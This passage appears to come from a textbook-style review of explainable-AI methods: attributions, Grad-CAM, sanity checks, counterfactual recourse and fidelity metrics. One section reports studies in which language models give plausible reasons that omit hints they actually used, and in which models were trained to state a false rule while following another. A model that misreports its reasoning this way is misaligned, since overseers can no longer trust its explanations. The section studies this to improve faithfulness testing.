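SHAP also gave 0.20 each from this baseline, but it can disagree with integrated gradients. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one at every blend of the baseline and the case. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They proved that a straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but this result does not cover methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values.

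The choice of baseline matters here too. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets no credit, even if the network relies on a dark area of a scan.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks, scores regions of an image instead of single pixels. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Filters in late layers tend to respond to larger things, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show roughly where those things are.

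The method first calculates how much each feature map matters to the class, and then adds the maps together using those weights:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ wₖAᵏ )

- y is the network's score for the class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
- Aᵏ is the k-th feature map in the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in its row i and column j.
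- Z is the number of cells in the feature map, so wₖ is the average gradient over the whole map.
- ReLU turns negative totals into zero.

The result is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for the widely used network VGG-16, so software enlarges it to fit the image.

For example, a photograph might show a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a layer might have only two feature maps. One responds to whiskers, with a value of 4 on the left and 0 on the right. The other responds to floppy ears, with 0 on the left and 3 on the right. If the weights for the class "cat" are 0.5 for whiskers and −0.5 for floppy ears, the weighted sums are 2 on the left and −1.5 on the right. ReLU changes the −1.5 to 0, so the heat map marks only the cat. If the weights are reversed for "dog", the heat map marks only the dog.

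Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because regions with those values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes marked more than the intended object and located it less accurately. But a user cannot tell from the finished map whether an unmarked region counted against the class or didn't matter.

Guided Backpropagation separates classes poorly. Its maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph were almost identical. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied its maps by those from Grad-CAM to get Guided Grad-CAM, which combines fine detail with some focus on the class. They showed 43 online workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation, compared with 50% for guessing.

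### The husky and the flute

All these methods need access to the network's internals, yet they only score places in the image and don't show what the network does with the pixels it uses. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed how features interact or what logic the network follows. The same limitation applies to the toy lender example. Another lender could use the formula 0.1 + 0.2D + 0.2L, and integrated gradients would again give the refused applicant 0.20 for each feature. But that lender would also refuse people with only one of the two problems, whom the first lender accepts.

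Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two heat maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. One explains why the image might show a Siberian husky, and the other explains why it might show a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, and both mark the dog's face and outline. Somebody who saw only the husky map might conclude that the network had recognised the dog by its features. But the flute map marks the same features, so the location of the marks cannot explain why the network prefers one label to the other.

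Researchers often demonstrate a heat-map method by showing only the map for the correct class, which Rudin argues is misleading. When the map for "husky" highlights the dog, both the explanation and the network seem right. But a method that mostly highlights edges will produce much the same map for every class, so the map for the correct class will look just as sensible even if the network is always wrong. Showing the maps for a few wrong classes as well would reveal the problem.

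A network may use the same pixels for both scores and weigh them differently, so two similar maps are not necessarily an error. Grad-CAM's maps also differ between classes more than Rudin's example might suggest. But even a map that marks only the husky would not show whether the network used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or something else there.

### The sanity checks of 2018

A more basic worry is that a heat map may hardly depend on the network. An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines sharp changes in brightness, uses no trained model, but its output can look very much like a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heat map depends on the network.

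The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the heat maps before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively from the output back to the input, and also randomised each layer on its own. They used Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. If a map stays the same when all the weights are random, it cannot help anyone find faults in what the network learned.

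The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The team trained each network until it was over 95% accurate on the shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the labels of its training images, but it can only guess on new ones. A method that explains the relationship between images and labels should give this network different maps from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

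| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | Outline of the object remains, but signs change | Outline remains, but signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positively |

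Guided Grad-CAM's heat maps also barely changed when the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. But on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's score on one measure of visual similarity was close to those of the two methods that failed.

The team also explained why outlines survive. In a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and different at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as some methods do, also preserves the picture, because multiplying an image by random numbers gives a noisy version of the image.

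### How researchers revised the tests

The first reply, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), concerned integrated gradients. It responded to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, which had found that the maps for handwritten digits ranked the pixels in nearly the same order with trained and random weights. Sundararajan and Taly traced this to two choices. The team had used a black baseline, which gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the network is, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. The team had also ignored the signs of the scores. Restoring the signs reduced the correlation between the two rankings to zero. This supports the scores more than the pictures, because a display that drops the signs still shows a convincing digit.

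Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some failures came from the choice of images. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even a random network's map may reasonably mark it. They built tasks in which a trained network had to use only part of the image. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test might be too weak to distinguish between methods.

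A map can also score well on the test without being accurate. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that pure random noise scores extremely well, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. Noise in gradient maps raises their scores for the same reason. Randomising the layers nearest the output also leaves the earlier layers intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map should ignore the lake both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues accepted that an explanation should change when the model does, but they recommended using the test only to detect whether the weights have any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

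Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, so that noise improves a method's score less. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. They applied the second version to ten methods on four combinations of network and image collection. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as a random map after the network was randomised, so they judged that all ten fell short in absolute terms.

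Researchers now treat the weight test mostly as a minimum requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the test and its later revisions. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version that randomises ten layers and adds a second test that shuffles the image's pixels. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

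The test is still useful for ruling out edge detection. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced a method whose maps can look like an edge detector's output, and compared the maps from a trained network with those from a fully randomised one on 100 photographs. The correlation averaged only 0.28, and the regions selected for the two networks overlapped by about 4%, so the maps depend heavily on what the network learned. Binder's noise example shows why these figures cannot establish that the maps mark the right pixels.

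### Finding a network that uses the wrong region

Heat maps can show that a network relies on something it shouldn't. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but was right on only 82% of the test images. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The team checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same and trained the network again. The retrained network was right on 90% of a more balanced test set.

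The heat map led the team to suspect that the network used gender, which they could check against the data, but it didn't prove this, because a face contains much else. The errors also suggested that the network used gender, as it had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Someone who looked at those errors first might have found the fault without a heat map.

Rudin also accepts that heat maps can help show which parts of an image a network does not use. They are therefore more useful for finding possible faults in a network than for ruling them out. If the map for a lung disease marks a printed label in the corner of the scan, a developer has good reason to investigate. This is one reason researchers compare heat maps with the regions that radiologists mark. Even if the map marks the lung, the network may be using the wrong property of it. A heat-map method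 that mostly traces outlines can also miss the fault entirely, because it can mark the lung while the network relies on the label.

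## Counterfactual and written explanations

Attributions and heat maps score the inputs to a decision, but a rejected applicant may care more about what would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Other methods explain a prediction by pointing to similar past cases or by giving reasons in ordinary sentences.

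In the toy lender example, removing either the refused applicant's debt or the late payment would lower the risk to 0.20 and reverse the refusal. Each change involves one feature, so the applicant has two equally near counterfactuals. Together they show that the lender accepts applicants with either problem alone and refuses only those with both, which SHAP's equal scores did not reveal.

### Searching for the nearest different decision

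Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding counterfactuals with the same optimisation software that trains networks. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original case, and f is the model.
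- y′ is the desired output, such as a risk just below the lender's limit of 0.30.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original case and the altered one.
- λ sets how much a missed target matters compared with distance. The search raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies. For five people with incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $90,000, the median is $40,000 and the typical gap from it is $10,000. A $10,000 change in income then counts as one unit. If the corresponding figure for debt is $2,000, paying off $2,000 counts the same.

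Adding up absolute changes also tends to keep the explanation short. If the formula squared each change, one change of two units would count as 4 and two changes of one unit would count as only 2, so the search would spread small changes over many features. With absolute values, both count as 2, and the search can put the whole change into the most effective feature. The formula needs adjusting for yes-or-no features, since MAD is zero whenever more than half the people share a value. For the toy lender, counting the changed features is simpler.

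Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one student, the same network produced these answers:

| Distance used in the search | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Student's actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
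| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer requires an impossible grade average, because a change of a few points in the average looks small next to changes in exam scores. The last answer changes only the exam score and is the easiest to explain to the student.

For the two Black students in the sample, the recommended distance produced counterfactuals that raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change their race, but this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual gives only one set of changes that would be enough to change the prediction.

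### What a query can verify

Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual exactly by submitting the altered case. An attribution can't be checked this way. A SHAP score, for example, doesn't predict how the model's output will change if the feature changes.

The query confirms that the change works, but not that it is the smallest change that does. The search can stop at a solution that is better only than similar ones, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other solutions as alternatives.

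A successful query also reveals little about nearby cases. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who stays in a job longer than advised could be refused again. The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant returns. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

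For photographs, the search often finds changes that are too small to be useful. Altering many pixels by amounts people can barely see can make an image network assign a different label. These alterations, called adversarial perturbations, satisfy the formula for a counterfactual, but they don't show a radiologist which features of a scan the network uses. Wachter and colleagues suspected that such images lie slightly outside the range of real ones, and concluded that counterfactuals weren't yet reliable explanations for images.

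### The choice among valid changes

A model with dozens of features can have many counterfactuals, and somebody must choose which ones to show. Using a distance formula doesn't make that choice neutral. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice, and neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

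Choosing which counterfactual to show also gives the lender power. An applicant might qualify for an expensive loan by earning more, and for a cheaper one by also reducing her debt. A lender may make more money by mentioning only the first option, even though that explanation is true. Showing every option would prevent this, but it would gradually reveal the model, which the lender may want to keep secret. Even a well-meant preference for easy changes can mislead applicants because, as Barocas and colleagues note, it can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something they cannot change, such as race.

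Another difficulty is that a change in someone's circumstances can alter several features at once. An applicant told to increase her income might take a better-paid job, but this resets her length of employment, and if the model also uses that feature, it may reject her application again. If she waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and she may need less extra income than she was told. The effort required varies from person to person and can change along the way, for example if the raise is harder to get than she expected.

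Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treated features as independent. They argued that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals have uses besides advice. For instance, a counterfactual can help someone find an error in their records, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to question a decision, but it doesn't make them reliable advice on how to change the outcome.

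### Feasible recourse

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within her control. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) separates several requirements that earlier work often treated as one. A counterfactual only has to receive the desired prediction. A feasible counterfactual must also change only what the person can alter and be consistent with causal relationships. The paper defines recourse as a feasible counterfactual that is close to the person's present situation and changes few features. It treats plausibility, meaning that the resulting profile resembles those of real people with good outcomes, as desirable but separate.

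These distinctions separate the toy applicant's two tied counterfactuals. She can pay off a debt but cannot undo a late payment, so only the first counterfactual offers immediate recourse. Its plausibility depends on the lender's other customers. If debt and late payments always occur together among them, as in the earlier example, the counterfactual describes someone unlike any customer in the records, with a late payment but no debt.

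Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to permitted actions. Their program finds the easiest combination of actions that reverses the decision, or proves that none exists, usually in under a tenth of a second. It can also list alternatives that change different sets of features. One applicant could get credit by raising her most recent payment from $0 to $790, or by raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

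They also used the program to audit whole models. On records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained versions of a linear model under increasing pressure to use few features. The error rate barely changed, but some versions left people with no recourse because of a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted. The team suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. In another experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data. For the median young applicant, the largest change needed in any feature rose from 14 to 66 percentile points. The proof that no action exists works only for linear models, not for neural networks.

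Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, proposed a simpler measure that works for any model that accepts queries. A feature's responsiveness is the share of its permitted changes that would reverse the decision. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

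Cheon and colleagues compared these scores with SHAP for a person who was refused credit by a model trained on real credit data. Each of SHAP's top four features either could not be changed or would not have reversed the decision if changed. The responsiveness scores identified two other features that could reverse it, monthly income and having multiple credit lines. They call the SHAP list "reasons without recourse". This matters in the United States, where lenders must give refused applicants reasons and often use attributions to choose them. SHAP may still have named the features that counted most against this person, even though changing them would not have helped. Responsiveness scores can also be ambiguous, because if every feature scores 0, the decision may be fixed or may be reversible only by changing two features at once.

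*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) accounts for how changing one feature affects others. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual, she would need to increase her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of any extra salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her savings, bringing her total to $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. The method therefore searches for the action that takes the least effort, calculating its effects on other features before querying the model. It can also reject advice that would fail, such as a change of job that resets the length of employment. However, it requires knowing how features affect one another and by how much, which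 Wachter and colleagues had considered impractical.

A change that most people could make may be out of reach for a particular applicant. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly applicants run out of options. They used artificial loan records modelled on German credit data, in which people can normally change four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They let each applicant change only a random subset of the four. A slow reference program, which was given the true causes, accepted only plausible results. A much faster neural network favoured plausible results but did not require them.

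| Features each applicant could change | Reference program found recourse | Network's advice reversed the decision | Network's advice was plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When only two features could change, the network still almost always reversed the decision, but about half of its advice described people unlikely to exist. Real applicants' limits are not random, so these percentages don't measure how many applicants lack recourse. They do show that a high success rate may depend on advice few people could follow.

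### Similar cases and separately written reasons

Some explanations present similar past cases, such as the tumours in Lipton's example. To find them, software searches for earlier cases that produced nearly the same outputs in a late layer of the network. The toy lender's three neurons output 1, 1, 1 for the refused applicant and 1, 0, 0 for somebody with only the debt. The closest matches are therefore other people with both problems, all of whom the lender refused. These matches show that the lender is consistent, but not which of the shared features mattered.

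A similar case with the opposite outcome is often more useful. A past applicant who had only the debt and got the loan is a counterfactual taken from the records, so it is certain to be realistic. But Ustun and colleagues point out that a search restricted to changes seen in the data can miss others that would work.

A second model can write explanations in sentences, as in DARPA's plan to train networks that generate explanations. The second model typically learns from reasons that people have written, so it learns what a good reason sounds like, but this doesn't ensure that it describes the first model accurately. For example, the two toy lenders make identical decisions where debt and late payments always occur together, although only the first lender uses late payments. A letter-writing model that sees only the application and the decision cannot tell the two lenders apart. If it has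 learned from loan officers' letters to mention late payments, it will be wrong about the second lender every time, and nothing in the letter will reveal the mistake.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The same network produces this text and the answer, and it may also use information that the text leaves out. The text is therefore not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer, though it can look like one. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually used to compute its answer.

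Researchers can test for some kinds of unfaithfulness without understanding the network. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should include that influence.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct choice in every worked example in the prompt was (A). Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

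Later models trained to reason at length did better, but still left out most of the hints they used. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and examined the cases in which the model had used one. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rest of an explanation that omits a hint may still be true. But the test can only detect influences that the researchers planted, so a model that passes may still leave out others.

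### The Pando experiment

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this limitation by training models to follow rules the researchers already knew. Each rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of ten labelled fields to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The team trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, each on 100,000 examples, and kept only those that followed their rule more than 95% of the time.

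A third of the models also learned to give their true rule as the reason for each decision. Another third learned to give a false rule that shared no fields with the true one, and the rest did not learn to give reasons. To get a reason from a model, the researchers started its reply with the decision and the word "because" and let it continue.

They then measured whether the reasons helped predict the model's decisions. They gave GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and asked it to guess the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

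| Extra information | Models trained on true reasons | Models trained on false reasons | Models trained on no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 73.1 | 76.4 |
| Plain gradient scores | 75.8 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.4 | 78.7 | 79.7 |

True reasons helped most, raising the score by almost nine points. False reasons lowered it by about two points, which is within the margin of error. They probably did little harm because GPT-5.1 could compare the stated rule with ten known decisions. They still had some effect, since its guesses named the misleading fields 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

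The attribution scores helped whether or not the reasons the model gave were true, because the scores came from its computation. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching scores varied mainly with whether a field was in the rule. Several other methods that use the network's internals gave no reliable benefit. Their scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, or carried almost no information about the rule. The gains were also modest. When a rule used four fields and the model had learned no reasons, every method's accuracy was between about 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

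The experiment shows that a model can follow one rule accurately while confidently stating another, and that stated reasons are valuable when they are true. True and false reasons can read equally well, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell them apart. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary language models give false reasons, because it used small models and simple rules, and the researchers deliberately trained models to give the false reasons.

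### Turning attributions into prose

Language models can also rewrite the output of other explanation methods. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for doctors. A random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and LIME scores the patient's measurements by their influence on the prediction. A language model, Mixtral, can then take the measurements, the prediction and LIME's scores, look up relevant passages in a medical reference collection, and write an explanation. Doctors can ask it follow-up questions.

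The rewritten text may be much easier to read than a list of scores, but it cannot contain more information about the forest than Mixtral received. If LIME's scores are wrong, the text repeats the error. The medical passages reduce the risk of false statements about diabetes, but they contain nothing about this forest. Mannocci and colleagues worry that a model whose glucose threshold differs from accepted guidelines will confuse doctors. But if the forest does use an unusual threshold, doctors need to know, and medical passages that steer the explanation towards the guidelines could hide the fault.

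In the version they tested, Mixtral made its own prediction from the patient's measurements and the medical passages, and explained that prediction instead of the forest's. The system showed this explanation only if the two predictions matched, which they did for 82% of patients. The forest was right 75% of the time and Mixtral 71%. Requiring a match is a sensible filter against obvious errors, but the doctor would still be reading Mixtral's reasons for the forest's prediction, and two models can agree for different reasons, as the two toy lenders do.

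Fluent text therefore does not by itself make an explanation more faithful, although it may make it more persuasive. A written explanation is more useful when it includes claims that somebody can check. Wachter and colleagues trained a network on similar diabetes data. According to one explanation of its predictions, a patient's risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. That claim is also easy to read, and a single query to the network would show whether it is true.

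## How closely explanations match the model

An explanation has fidelity if it reproduces the model's outputs, and it is faithful if it names what the model used to compute them. The second toy lender shows that an explanation can have one property without the other. The lender's formula is 0.1 + 0.4D, and each of its customers has either both high debt and a late payment or neither. An explanation that uses the formula 0.1 + 0.4L gives the same risk as the model for every customer, so its fidelity is perfect, but it isn't faithful because the model ignores late payments. The statement "this model uses only debt" is faithful, but it doesn't give enough information to calculate a risk.

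Neither property can be judged from the explanation alone. The formula 0.1 + 0.4L looks sensible because people expect lenders to care about late payments. Similarly, a radiologist who approves of a heat map is judging whether the network should use the marked region, which doesn't show that it does. If an explanation looks odd, the fault could be in the model or in the explanation method. Researchers therefore need tests that compare explanations with the model. Randomising a network's weights can expose a method that barely depends on the network, but a method that passes this test may still be wrong.

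### Deleting the highest-scoring features

A common test deletes the features with the highest scores in an explanation and runs the model again. If the model relied on those features, its accuracy should fall quickly. The test takes little computation, but a photograph with patches greyed out is unlike the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but reached 63.53% when they retrained the network on images altered in the same way. The remaining tenth therefore held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look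 of the images.

The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, deletes the pixels an explanation ranks highest from all the training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy means a better score for the explanation. On photographs of objects, food and birds, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

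Retraining has its own problem, because it produces a different model. The second toy lender uses only debt. If a tester deletes debt and retrains, the new model will use late payments and be just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly names debt will get the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues knew that duplicated information could delay the drop in accuracy, and they suggested deleting different fractions of the features to find where it occurs. But here accuracy drops only after both features are deleted, which doesn't reveal which one the original model used.

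The test also favours maps that highlight solid patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed heat maps in two ways before applying it. Smoothing uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet one method improved the average score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. Smoothing makes the test delete solid patches, which removes more of the picture's content than deleting scattered pixels does. Retrained networks were 28% accurate on bird photographs when half of each image was deleted as one random rectangle, but 71% accurate when half was deleted as scattered random pixels. Neither deletion used any information about the network, so a better score doesn't prove that a map is more faithful.

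### Models with a known rule

Another approach is to explain a model that people can already read. The branches of a decision tree show exactly how it reaches each prediction, so an explanation can be compared with the correct one. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used trees to test fidelity metrics in two experiments with datasets of 52,000 images, and concluded that current metrics were not reliable enough for real use. The Pando experiment applied the same principle to language models trained on known rules. However, a method or metric that works on a small tree may still fail on a large network.

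### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, automated this idea. They compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that draw a curve for each feature:

- **Partial dependence** sets the feature to one value in every record, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values gives the curve.
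- **Accumulated local effects** divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For the records in each interval, it moves the feature from one end of the interval to the other and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these changes gives the curve. The small moves avoid most of the unrealistic cases that partial dependence creates when features are correlated.

SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer had to convert the explanations into curves. They plotted each feature's attributions against its values and averaged them in 20 groups. For LIME, they first multiplied each slope by the feature's distance from its average.

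To predict a new case, they read each curve at the case's values and added up the readings, plus a constant to set the average level. They fitted nothing else, so that the score would depend only on the explanation. The score is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that these predictions account for. A perfect copy scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

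The experiment used 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, spam and diabetes, with between 270 and 8,192 records each. For each dataset, Selbæk and Hammer trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees), neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated this on 20 random splits, scoring the explanations on held-out records each time. As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but breaks their connection to the feature's values.

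| Method | Share of variance recovered | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The scores collapsed after shuffling, which shows that they depend on what the explanations contain. SHAP's lead over the other methods was statistically significant, but the difference between the two curve methods was not. LIME's low score was largely a problem of scale, because its settings shrink the slopes. When Selbæk and Hammer fitted a multiplier to each curve, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP reached 0.823 and the curve methods about 0.81.

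A second control, which used no explanation method, averaged the model's own predictions in the same 20 groups and scored 0.781 with fitted multipliers. SHAP and the curve methods did only slightly better, and LIME did worse, contrary to the paper's claim that every method beat the control. A high score is therefore good evidence of fidelity but much weaker evidence that the attributions are faithful.

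SHAP's lead also depended on correlated features. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the best possible additive description of a model, meaning one that sums a separate effect for each feature. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on each of five artificial datasets with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features were correlated. The real-data average leaves out a dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that the failure dominated the results.

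### Metrics that prefer damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the metrics researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged each explanation by adding noise at three levels or by shuffling its curves, and recorded how often each metric ranked the original above the damaged copy, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Metric | What it measures | Correct, all damage | Correct, shuffled only |
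|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the effect of replacing groups of features | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding predictions | Share of variance recovered | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes after a slight change to the input | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Whether attributions predict the effect of small random changes | 73.8% | 34.7% |
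| Sparseness | How unequally the credit is divided | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the credit is spread | 32.4% | 28.3% |

The shuffled explanation usually scored better on infidelity than the original, probably because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects. Damaged explanations scored better than the originals on sparseness and complexity at every level of noise. Noise tends to inflate a few features, which makes an explanation look simpler. Sparseness and complexity aren't meant to measure faithfulness, but a reader who sees them in a benchmark could easily assume that a better score means a more faithful explanation.

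The max-sensitivity result also needs careful interpretation, since an explanation that was identical for every input would get a perfect score. Because the experiment damaged curves, it may favour the paper's own curve-based test. Even so, that test's results were not distinguishable from those of faithfulness correlation.

### What an additive description leaves out

Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictions with the real outcomes on the eight datasets with yes-or-no answers. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The black boxes averaged 0.917 across the four model families. An additive model, with one smooth curve per feature fitted directly to the outcomes, reached 0.900. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, and a linear model reached 0.883.

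Selbæk and Hammer think this weighs somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because a developer could keep the black box's extra accuracy and still get explanations nearly as informative as the additive model. But the black box's advantage came mainly from interactions between features, which these explanations cannot show, so they are least informative about the part of the model that justifies using it. Selbæk and Hammer accept that a fidelity score cannot settle the debate.

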